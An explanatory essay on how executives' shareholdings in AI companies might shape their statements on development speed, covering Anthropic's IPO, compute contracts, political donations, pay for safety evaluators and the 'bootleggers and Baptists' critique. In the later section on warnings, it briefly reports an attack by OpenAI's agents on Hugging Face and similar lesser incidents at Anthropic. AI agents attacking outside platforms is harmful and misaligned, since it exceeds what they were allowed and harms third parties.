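# Financial stakes, motivated reasoning and mission-driven governance in AI companies

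## Who owns what, and what is being claimed

A small number of companies build the most capable AI systems. Anthropic makes the Claude models and OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Google DeepMind is the AI laboratory of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Meta also trains its own models, as does SpaceX, the rocket company, which bought Elon Musk's AI firm xAI in February 2026. Their executives often speak publicly about deployment speed, which is how soon and how widely a company trains, releases and connects more capable systems. Most of these executives also have a financial stake in the question, meaning that they own or have a claim to something whose value depends on what the company decides.

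People often attribute what AI company leaders say to their financial stakes. A lawyer for Musk did so in a California courtroom in May 2026, when he asked OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, "You just happen to be $30 billion richer?" Brockman replied that pay was "secondary to the mission" (Daily Tribune, *Brockman reveals nearly $30-billion stake in OpenAI amid Musk lawsuit*, 2026). Neither remark does much to establish whether the stake affected what he said. A conflict of interest is a situation in which a private interest could sway a judgement that someone makes on others' behalf. Brockman had one whether or not the money influenced him, and the claim that it did needs separate evidence.

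Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), and so is the commercial company under OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects. The form does not cap profits or stop executives from owning shares. In its prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public, Anthropic describes the shareholders' side of this balance as "the pecuniary interests of our stockholders" (quoted in Financial Express).

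### The holdings

On 18 November 2026, Anthropic priced its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the general public, at $83 a share, and trading began on the Nasdaq exchange the next day. According to Hürriyet Daily News, the company sold 980 million shares for about $81 billion, the largest IPO on record. Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* reports that seven technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, bought another $26 billion of stock privately. The shares first traded at $111.50, then fell to around $99.

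*Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) values the company at $1.5 trillion at the offer price. Private investors had valued it at $965 billion in May. The $1.5 trillion figure is "fully diluted", so it counts existing shares, options, promised shares and about 2 billion shares reserved for future grants. *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) puts the value at about $1.1 trillion, based on the roughly 13.2 billion shares in existence after the sale.

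The founders' percentage also depends on which share count is used. According to press reports, Anthropic's seven co-founders own about 10% of the company. Before the sale, they held a total of 1.70 billion shares, or a little over 9% of the fully diluted count and nearly 13% of the shares in existence. At $83 a share, those shares come to $141 billion; Reuters, in the Korea Times report, valued them at "nearly $150 billion".

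The reliability of each executive's figure depends on its source. Anthropic and SpaceX had to disclose their leaders' shares before selling stock to the public, and a false statement in such a filing carries legal penalties. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reproduces the Anthropic list, and Avcioglu (2026), in *SpaceX IPO filing shows $4.3B quarterly loss, Musk’s grip on voting power*, summarises the SpaceX one. Brockman gave his figure in court, as Associated Press' *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026) reported, but OpenAI has no listed shares, so the value of his stake is based on what private investors last paid. Meta is a listed company, and public filings often disclose holdings like those of its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as Mint pointed out in April 2026, but his entry below relies on Mint's general description and not on a filing. The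 entry for Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, relies on the same Mint article, and the entry for Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, relies on AFP's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026).

| Person | Holding | Value | Origin and date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive, Anthropic | 237.3 million shares after the IPO | $19.7 billion at $83 | Filing, holdings at 30 September 2026 less IPO sales; Financial Express |
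| Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah, co-founders, Anthropic | 238.0 to 240.8 million shares each after the IPO | $19.8 to $20.0 billion each at $83 | As above |
| Greg Brockman, president, OpenAI | About 3.5% of OpenAI (his figure divided by the company's $852 billion valuation) | Nearly $30 billion | Testimony, 4 May 2026; Associated Press |
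| Sam Altman, chief executive, OpenAI | No direct equity in OpenAI; shares in many startups | No total | Press, April 2026; Mint |
| Elon Musk, chief executive, SpaceX | 12.3% of Class A and 93.6% of Class B shares, with 85.1% of votes | No dollar figure | Filing, 20 May 2026; Avcioglu |
| Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive, Meta | Wealth largely in Meta shares | None given by Mint | Press, April 2026; Mint |
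| Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet | No shareholding named | No figure | Press, August 2026; AFP |

Some lists give Dario Amodei 245.3 million shares before the IPO, but that includes 4.6 million that belong to charitable funds and that he only votes. All the founders' totals include a small quantity of options and promised shares. Each of the seven founders sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering, for about $280 million. According to the company announcement in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Prices Class A Common Stock IPO at 83 Dollars Per Share* (2026), existing holders sold exactly seven times that number, so the founders appear to have been the only insiders who sold. Each kept more than 98% of their shares, and a one-dollar move in the share price now changes the value of each founder's holding by roughly $240 million.

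However, Mint's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut* notes that each founder has pledged 80% of their personal equity to philanthropic causes. If they all honor the pledge, each will have about $4 billion left at the offer price. Freedom Bunker counts employee options on 1.77 billion shares at an average exercise price of $2.91. At $83 a share, those options are worth about $142 billion, roughly as much as the seven founders' shares combined.

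Altman's row is the easiest to misread because he has no direct equity in OpenAI and drew a salary of $66,000 in 2024. But he owns shares in companies that do business with OpenAI, and those meet the definition of a financial stake just as OpenAI shares would.

Musk's stake in SpaceX is large, but only part of it is a stake in AI. SpaceX went public in June at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, and most of its sales come from satellite internet. Its AI division lost $2.47 billion on revenue of $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Korea Herald's *SpaceX IPO filing lays bare losses and Musk control*. But the division also rents computing capacity to Anthropic, a direct competitor, for $1.25 billion a month over three years, under a contract described in Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto*. That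 is $15 billion a year, or four fifths of SpaceX's 2025 revenue. Musk therefore gains when a rival grows, as does Alphabet, Hassabis's employer, which owns more than 5% of Anthropic. A table of each executive's shares in his or her own company understates how much these companies' finances depend on one another.

### What they said about pace

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for the industry to "pace the frontier", meaning slow the race for the most capable models. Two months later, he said in a video for prospective investors that "we can create an age of miracles" if the work goes right, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). He added that Anthropic had to manage the risks and run a viable business. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the prospectus, concludes that Anthropic will slow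 down only together with its competitors.

Altman agreed in September that "we need to pace the frontier" and Musk posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. Altman has also said that OpenAI delayed its stock market listing to deal with safety concerns. The Indian outlet ETV Bharat reported the same month that Zuckerberg implied the industry did not need a joint slowdown, while pointing out that Meta had delayed a model over safety. Brockman told the court in May that OpenAI's mission had not changed, which does not settle how fast the company should move.

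CzechCrunch's *Má Nobelovku za chemii, fandí Liverpoolu* reported in January that Hassabis sympathized with slowing down but said he worked inside a geopolitical and corporate machine, and that the real world was perhaps not where he would wish it to be. By August he felt artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that matches human thinking, was "close at hand".

On the whole, these statements do not call for more speed. Anyone who explains them by money must therefore argue either that they are insincere or that caution is also profitable. Critics of Amodei have long argued the second. *The Making Of Dario Amodei*, a 2025 profile in Big Technology, reports that some in Silicon Valley think he wants to slow AI progress and shut out the competition. If the same commercial interest can explain both a call to hurry and a call to wait, the explanation needs to be stated precisely.

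### Four claims in one

Much of the confusion comes from conflating lying with motivated reasoning. Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. It works through ordinary choices about which reports to read closely, how hard to test an unwelcome result and when to stop looking. Suppose an executive receives two safety evaluations of a new model, one alarming and one reassuring. She asks three colleagues to look for flaws in the alarming one and files the other. Both probably have flaws, but she will hear only about those in the alarming one. She then sincerely believes that the model is fit for release, whereas a liar would say so without believing it.

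"They say it because of the money" can be an accusation of lying, meaning that an executive thinks a release is dangerous but calls it safe to profit from it. Evidence of this would be emails, diaries, instructions to staff or share sales just before bad news that contradict the executive's public statements. Litigation is good at uncovering such material. But a private wish to be rich, such as the one in the 2017 journal entry that Musk's lawyer put to Brockman, is not by itself evidence of a lie. The diary would also have to show that the writer didn't believe what he was telling others.

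Perhaps more often, the speaker means that the executive sincerely believes what is in their financial interest to believe. Diaries will not reveal this, because the executive's private and public statements agree. Better evidence would be views that shift after the executive receives shares, shift back after a sale, and differ from those of people who have the same information but no shares. Experiments that assign stakes at random provide stronger evidence, because they rule out systematic prior differences between people with and without a stake.

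The belief may also have come before the money. People who think that advanced AI is near and that they should be the ones to build it start or join AI companies, while people who think otherwise stay away or leave. Statements made before someone acquired a stake would support this explanation, as would a record of who turned such jobs down. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010, four years before Google bought it for a reported $650 million, and says that he has worked towards AGI his whole life. Brockman testified that he received his equity in 2018, when OpenAI's commercial success was uncertain. Both histories fit this explanation, but a growing fortune could still have made the belief harder to give up later.

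The remaining possibility is that the company's position would be much the same whoever led it. Pressure from competitors, investors and computing contracts would push any chief executive towards similar policies, and a board might replace one who resisted. Hassabis, speaking from the inside, comes close to this view in his remark about the corporate machine. One could test it by checking whether policy changes when the leader does, or by comparing leaders who have very different holdings but face similar pressure. Altman and Dario Amodei make a rough pair. If their rival companies move at about the same speed, although one chief executive has no direct equity and the other has nearly $20 billion of it, then direct equity explains little of that speed. Altman's outside investments weaken the comparison somewhat.

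A change of leader is no better a test of whether position or selection explains how leaders behave. In August 2026 Hassabis handed the daily running of Google DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then its chief technology officer. If the laboratory's pace stays the same, that would be consistent with the claim that a leader's position determines their behavior. It would fit selection equally well, because a company that promotes from within draws the successor from the same self-chosen group as the predecessor. Only a leader from outside that group, under the same commercial pressure, would help distinguish the two explanations, and AI companies seldom appoint one.

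All four claims can be true of one company at once, and even of one person over a career, but they call for different remedies. Disclosure rules and penalties catch liars but do little about sincere error, which a company would have to address by moving the decision to people without a stake. If selection explains the decisions, taking away the shares would change little, and people with other convictions would have to join those who decide. If the company's competitive position explains them, changing pay or personnel at a single company won't help much, because the pressure comes from competitors, whom only a common rule could bind.

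## The view that money pushes executives towards speed

Former employees who make this argument rarely accuse executives of lying about the dangers. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives", according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). Yet he also said that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His complaint was about pressure, and he said in Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

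Coxon left after four months, two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested (become his to keep), so speaking out cost him those shares. But he still owns equity in OpenAI. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, so he was predicting what the pressure would do.

Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's safety work, said on leaving in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. He then joined Anthropic. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Steven Adler, another former OpenAI safety researcher, now says many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Both remarks describe companies that need to sell and to win, not an executive's personal fortune. Anyone who blames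 the owners' money therefore has to explain how it creates that need.

### Growth, contracts and departures

A company's share price depends on how much investors expect its earnings to grow. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) reports that Anthropic forecast revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, about four times its pace at the time. Customers who pay by usage supplied 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), so its revenue depends directly on how much customers use Claude. A founder who postpones a release also postpones the income from it, and investors may then expect more delays. Lucas Wyland Walter, a software entrepreneur, told Observer that Anthropic would have to show investors that safety is "not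 a reason for slower growth".

Executives at both companies deny that safety and capability inherently conflict. They argue that more powerful models also tend to follow users' intentions better, as Fortune (2026) reported in September. That may be true, but a model that follows users' intentions better is also more useful to users who intend harm.

Anthropic has also signed contracts that it can pay for only if it keeps growing. By 10 November 2026 it had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing capacity ("compute"), with $70.7 billion due by the end of September 2027. Its revenue in the September quarter was $17 billion, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. At that pace, annual revenue would be $68 billion, less than the first year's payments. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió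 a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026), which uses a slightly earlier total, reports that $447.5 billion is due before the end of 2030. After the first year, payments would therefore average about $116 billion a year, or 1.7 times annual revenue at the current pace.

Anthropic owes much of this whether or not it uses the computers. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," the company wrote in a draft prospectus quoted in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. Another contract penalizes slow growth. Anthropic may pay some of its lease bills to the chip company Broadcom with up to $42 billion of convertible notes, loans the lender can exchange for shares. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, the interest rate on these notes rises from 9% to 13% if Anthropic misses agreed revenue conditions,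 and Broadcom may then convert them at 85% of the market price. Conversion would leave existing shareholders, including the founders, with a smaller part of the company.

However, the headline total overstates the pressure. About $213.8 billion of it is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and regulatory approval, and Anthropic can leave its contract with SpaceX on 90 days' notice from March 2027. Anthropic held $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the November share sales brought in roughly $100 billion more. It could afford to delay a release by several months, but not to go several years without growth.

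The contracts also create more pressure to sell than to train. Anthropic spent less than a third of its compute bill in the first half of 2026 on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), and customers wanted more capacity than it had. In principle, it could earn more for a while by moving computers from research to paying customers. But cheaper rival models appear every month, so it would soon have to charge less for an old model. The pressure to keep training comes from competition rather than from anyone's shares.

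Departures can shift the balance of opinion in a company even if nobody changes their mind. If 30 of a laboratory's 100 researchers think its next model is too dangerous to release, and 15 of those 30 resign, the share who are worried falls from 30% to about 18%. The remaining staff hear fewer objections and may take the quiet as evidence that the objections were weak. Growth can have the same effect if new recruits care less about safety than existing staff. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, and former staff told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture.

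Dario Amodei has wondered whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons, according to Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026). One applicant recalled an interviewer asking how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. The question shows that Anthropic takes the problem seriously, but it is a weak filter because the right answer is easy to guess and some candidates pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching.

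### A worked example

Numbers make it easier to examine the claim that owners do not bear the harm to outsiders. Suppose a founder holds $20 billion of shares in a company worth $1.5 trillion. Releasing a model early would add 5% to the company's value, but it would also carry a probability q of a disaster that destroys the company and costs everyone else $6 trillion.

If all goes well, the founder gains $1 billion. If it does not, the founder loses $20 billion. The two sides balance when

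(1 − q) × $1 billion = q × $20 billion,

which gives q = 1/21, or about 5%. For society as a whole, the gain is the full $75 billion and the loss is the company's $1.5 trillion plus the outsiders' $6 trillion:

(1 − q) × $75 billion = q × $7,500 billion.

Here q = 1/101, or about 1%. Between 1% and 5%, the release has a positive expected value for the founder but a negative one for society. At 3%, for instance, the founder's expected gain is $370 million, while society's expected loss is about $152 billion.

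The size of the founder's stake does not affect this result, because it multiplies both the possible gain and the possible loss and so cancels out. Someone with $20 million of shares would gain $1 million or lose $20 million, and would also break even at about 5%. The gap exists because society's calculation includes the $6 trillion and the founder's does not. Lawsuits could not close the gap, because the damage is four times what the company was worth before the disaster.

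The size of the shareholding starts to matter once the founder cares about something besides the shares. Suppose that by causing the disaster the founder would also lose their reputation, their clear conscience or perhaps their life, and that they would give up $20 billion to avoid this. That loss doesn't grow with the shareholding, so it has less influence on the decision when the shareholding is larger.

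| Founder's shares | Other personal loss in a disaster | Founder breaks even at |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $200 billion | $20 billion | 4.3% |
| $20 billion | $20 billion | 2.4% |
| $4 billion | $20 billion | 0.8% |

A founder with $20 billion of shares would have to put the other losses at $80 billion, four times the stake, to be as cautious as society. The last row shows roughly where each Anthropic founder would be after giving 80% of their shares to charity. But the pledge makes a founder more cautious only if they care less about the donated money than about their own. Someone who badly wants to fund malaria research still has the full $20 billion at stake in the release.

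Two of the example's assumptions favor the critics. The first is that outsiders gain nothing from an early release, although a better model might speed up medical research or make other firms more productive. If outsiders would gain $300 billion when the release goes well, society also breaks even at about 5% and the gap disappears. If they would gain more, the founder is too cautious. People who disagree about speed often disagree about how much outsiders would gain.

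The example also treats every dollar as equally valuable to the founder, but most people would mind losing a fortune far more than they would enjoy adding 5% to it. If each doubling of wealth is worth the same to the founder, and the founder has $280 million outside the company (about what each Anthropic co-founder made in the listing), the founder breaks even at about 1.1%, close to society's figure. A very rich person with nearly all their wealth in one company may therefore have good selfish reasons to be careful with that company.

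### Whether fear of death closes the gap

The executive who knowingly risks human extinction for a slightly higher share price is a caricature. Extinction would kill executives and their families too, and few people would take that risk if they saw it clearly.

A founder's wish to survive has no bearing on disasters they would live through. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals and power grids across a continent could cost trillions of dollars, and most executives would survive it. Even in an extinction, the founder's death is a small part of the total loss. At a deliberately low value of $1 million for each of 8 billion lives, the harm to others comes to $8,000 trillion, and society should refuse the release unless the risk is below about one in 100,000. A founder with $20 billion of shares would have to value their own survival at more than $100 trillion to be equally strict.

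The reply also assumes that the founder knows q. If the true risk is 3% but the founder sincerely puts it at one in a million, fear of death will not stop the release. Motivated reasoning would cause this kind of error by lowering the estimate before anyone does the calculation. A founder who expects a competitor to release a similar model anyway will also think that waiting does little for their own safety.

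### Political spending

Campaigners against the industry's influence point to its leaders' spending on elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections but may not donate to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. It has raised $125 million, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Its donors include Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Benjamin Horowitz, whose venture capital firm has put large sums into AI companies. An affiliated committee, Think Big, spent over $8 million against Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had backed AI regulation. Bores lost his race for Congress in June and blamed AI "oligarchs".

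In a statement to Fox News' *AI power players pour cash into competitive primaries* (2026), the group describes its goal as a single national framework that keeps the United States ahead of China and protects users. Its opponents want states to stay free to set their own rules, which are often stricter. Guardrails Alliance, a campaign group that favors stronger safeguards, has said it will oppose candidates backed by the AI industry, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. That policy in effect accuses the industry of buying lenient lawmakers. Guardrails Alliance has also spent more than $1 million on campaigns against two candidates who lost: Jimmy Gomez, a California congressman, and Aaron Flint, a Montana Republican whom Leading the Future's network had supported.

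Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future and promised another $25 million. They also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., Donald Trump's super PAC, as The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman donates $25 million to Trump's MAGA Inc* reported. Brockman's largest previous political donation was $5,400. In an interview reported in Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*, he said he wanted to support politicians who stood up for AI when it was unpopular, and that OpenAI's mission was "bigger than companies".

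The gift to Leading the Future would make sense as an investment. It cost less than a thousandth of his nearly $30 billion stake in OpenAI, so it would pay for itself if it raised the company's value by 0.1%. But he might have written the same check if he sincerely believed that AI would benefit humanity and that state laws would slow it down. The donations show that he prefers lighter or more uniform rules, but they don't show why.

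Brockman's retreat from funding the super PAC is more informative. In an internal message quoted in Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*, he wrote that the super PAC had "become so much of a distraction for people here" and that he had no plans to give more. Employees had warned that his donations were hurting OpenAI's reputation and could drive talented staff to Anthropic, according to Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك"* (2026), which relays leaked messages first published by Semafor. Staff opinion can evidently outweigh a political investment, but this doesn't show that conscience outweighed money, because losing researchers to a rival would also have lowered the value of his shares.

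Anthropic's political donations are hard to reconcile with the view that a large stake predicts a preference for light rules. The company supplied half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more government oversight of AI. Yet each of Anthropic's seven founders has a holding about two thirds the size of Brockman's. The view is consistent with these facts only if oversight also suits Anthropic's business.

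Leading the Future's candidates lost most of their competitive races in November, and most of its money went to likely winners, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. In the article, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, argues that Leading the Future aimed to intimidate sitting lawmakers out of regulating at all. Losing a few seats would not defeat that aim, since a legislator who saw $8 million spent against Bores may hesitate to sponsor a similar bill.

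### Whether safety staff should own shares

Founders rarely test models themselves. They rely on employees to judge whether a model is safe to release, and AI companies pay most of those employees partly in shares. In *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, a short 2024 post, Adam Scholl calls this an extreme conflict of interest. The people whose job is to warn of danger could lose huge sums if they do, because the shares would probably fall if the company stopped releasing models. Scholl proposes paying them in cash instead.

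Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy to work on Claude's character at Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he acknowledges "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives" from his equity. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave the company or see the shares fall. One reader replied that someone in such a role should avoid having a huge sum to lose.

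There are reasonable arguments for letting safety staff keep shares. An employee who turns down equity gives up money that could fund safety research elsewhere. If the company does not replace the equity with cash, safety jobs will pay less than jobs making models more capable, and fewer good people will take them. Colleagues may also listen more closely to an objector who stands to lose as much as they do. Salaries, friendships and the wish to be respected at work can still bias someone who owns no shares.

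Shares are probably only one of several biases affecting the people who assess models for release, and the others need attention too. But shares are unusual because a company can remove them by changing a contract. Young companies often pay in shares because they are short of cash. Anthropic no longer is, and only a small fraction of its staff assess its models for release. A rule against holding shares would also have to cover outside investments, since Carlsmith already held shares in other companies whose value rises and falls with the AI industry. Paying evaluators in cash would improve only the estimate of the risk. In the worked example, an evaluator with no shares could correctly report a 3% chance of disaster, and the founder would still expect to profit from the release.

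## The view that warnings and calls for a slowdown also serve profit

AI executives also face the opposite accusation, that they exaggerate the dangers for money. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, suggested this on a podcast in May 2025. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he accepted that mass job losses and loss of control were "legitimate things to worry about" but thought Anthropic was hyping them beyond the evidence because it had "an agenda".

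Critics disagree about how warnings serve profit. On the marketing theory, warnings are advertisements, because calling a model dangerous implies that it is powerful. On the capture theory, warnings help companies achieve regulatory capture, which means shaping the rules that govern them to serve themselves. In this case, the warnings help bring about laws that established companies can afford to comply with and newcomers cannot. The two theories need different evidence, since a warning can help sell a product without leading to any law.

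### Warnings as advertising

Many warnings about AI describe abilities that customers would pay for. An employer who hears that AI will replace office workers also hears that it can do office work. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape", a claim that could also serve as advertising. Quartz wrote that his January essay read partly as "a positioning statement".

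Investors treat some safety announcements as product news. In an essay on 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own to improve security, and that Claude had sped up the work. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026). Anthropic's own shares rose 5%, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, which cited CNBC. But the stock had been volatile since its listing, and one day's trading can't show that the essay caused the rise.

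A warning that works as advertising was not necessarily meant as advertising, since any honest warning about a powerful product makes people aware of its power. Warnings that make the product look bad are more informative about motive, because few advertisers would volunteer them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) discussed a July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He admitted that similar but less serious incidents had happened at Anthropic, partly because it had not properly filtered out faulty training environments. He also said that researchers still understood only a tiny fraction of what goes on inside the models, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026).

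The prospectus also fits poorly with the marketing theory. If talk of catastrophe raised Anthropic's value, the company had good reason to emphasize it to potential investors. Yet Mowshowitz found that the prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger "quite a lot". Anthropic also had a legal reason to describe the danger fully. John Coffee, a securities lawyer at Columbia, says in Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* that disclosing risks in an approved filing limits a company's liability for fraud if disaster strikes. A defender of the theory could reply that danger attracts customers but frightens shareholders, so the company adjusts its message to the audience. That is possible, but the theory would then fit whether the company stressed the danger or played it down.

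Amodei is open about wanting caution to be good for business. His strategy, which he calls a "race to the top", is to make AI companies compete on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. He says the same sometimes happens with customers. Evidence that a reputation for safety brings in staff and revenue therefore fits both his account and his critics'.

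### Bootleggers and Baptists

Economics has an older version of the capture theory. In 1983 the American economist Bruce Yandle published an article called "Bootleggers and Baptists", after two groups that supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws for moral reasons, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they closed the legal shops for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws, and the bootleggers could profit without defending them in public. Yandle thought similar coalitions helped explain why companies often back safety and environmental rules, particularly rules that burden their competitors more.

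The Baptists in this story may be sincere and even right, since a Sunday ban might both reduce drinking and enrich smugglers. But the smugglers' support should make a legislator look closely at how the law is written, because a tax on alcohol might also reduce drinking and would benefit smugglers less.

Marc Andreessen, the investor who now helps fund Leading the Future, applied the idea of Baptists and bootleggers to AI in his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". His Baptists were people who truly believed that AI could cause a catastrophe. His bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected a few approved AI companies from startups and open-source software. He expected the bootleggers to win, as he thought they had in banking after 2008, when new rules left the biggest banks bigger. Andreessen's firm invests in AI startups, so he also had a financial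 stake in the argument.

In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that he said was hurting startups. He was accusing one company of being both moralist and profiteer, roles that different people played in Yandle's story. Amodei replied in a public statement a week later that Anthropic sold to tens of thousands of startups and had no interest in harming them, and that the California safety law it had backed exempted companies with revenue below $500 million.

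Amodei could also have pointed to his position that June on a proposal by Republicans in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The ban would have freed Anthropic and other AI companies from state rules. Amodei called it "too blunt" and asked for a federal transparency standard, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. But he said Anthropic already published the information such a standard would require, so it would have required little change from his company.

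### The September essay

*We Must Pace the Frontier* is the critics' best example. Amodei published it on 12 September 2026, while Anthropic was preparing its stock market listing. He wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which AI models improve, because AI was speeding up the development of more AI and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a badly behaved group of agents could do.

He proposed three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. At Anthropic, these evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish their findings without the company's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information but not delete a finding because it was unfavorable. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need a waiver from the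 American government, because competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law. Third, democracies would negotiate with authoritarian governments, above all China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of possible agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

Anthropic committed itself only to letting the evaluators inspect the company. As Infobae pointed out, that is not the same as slowing down, and every part of the plan that involved slowing down depended on other people. Amodei's defenders can reply that a company that slows down alone mostly hands its lead to a competitor. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had already described this as the industry's common view in July, when more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a letter supporting an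 international framework.

Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed the essay within two days. President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express responds by citing George Stigler, an economist who argued in 1971 that an industry usually acquires its regulation for its own benefit. On that view, the executives' endorsements are a reason for suspicion.

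The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes the fullest case for a commercial motive. It predicts that costly rules would "strangle new companies in the cradle" and protect Anthropic from open models, which anyone can download and run. It also questions whether the evaluators are independent. METR, the research group Amodei named as an example, says it takes no money from AI companies. But the magazine says METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, which gives Accenture an obvious conflict of interest. That conflict is a reason to change who pays the evaluators, whether or not Amodei is sincere.

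Others saw the essay as publicity for the listing. Alberto mentions this reading in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* but chooses to take Amodei at his word. The timing fits, but the publicity was risky. Hindustan Times reported that the underwriters might lower the valuation or postpone the sale. Altman called it "an ill-advised moment to go public", which the newspaper took as a dig at his rival. Brad Gerstner, an Anthropic investor, replied that "the market knows how to price risk." The offer price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, below the $2 trillion mentioned in the press in September. Nobody knows how much of that difference, if any, came from the essay.

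The prospectus of 26 October gave skeptics further grounds for doubt. In Mowshowitz's summary, Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators unilaterally, but the rest of the plan had to apply across the industry. He also reads the core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, which is the process Amodei wanted to slow. He says the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to close the loop. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, had already said in June that an earlier Anthropic proposal for a coordinated slowdown was not "a genuine call to slow down", according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

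Eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic went further than its prospectus had suggested. Amodei announced in his second essay that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, from November to January. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model in research to make later models more capable. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would cut that lead in half.

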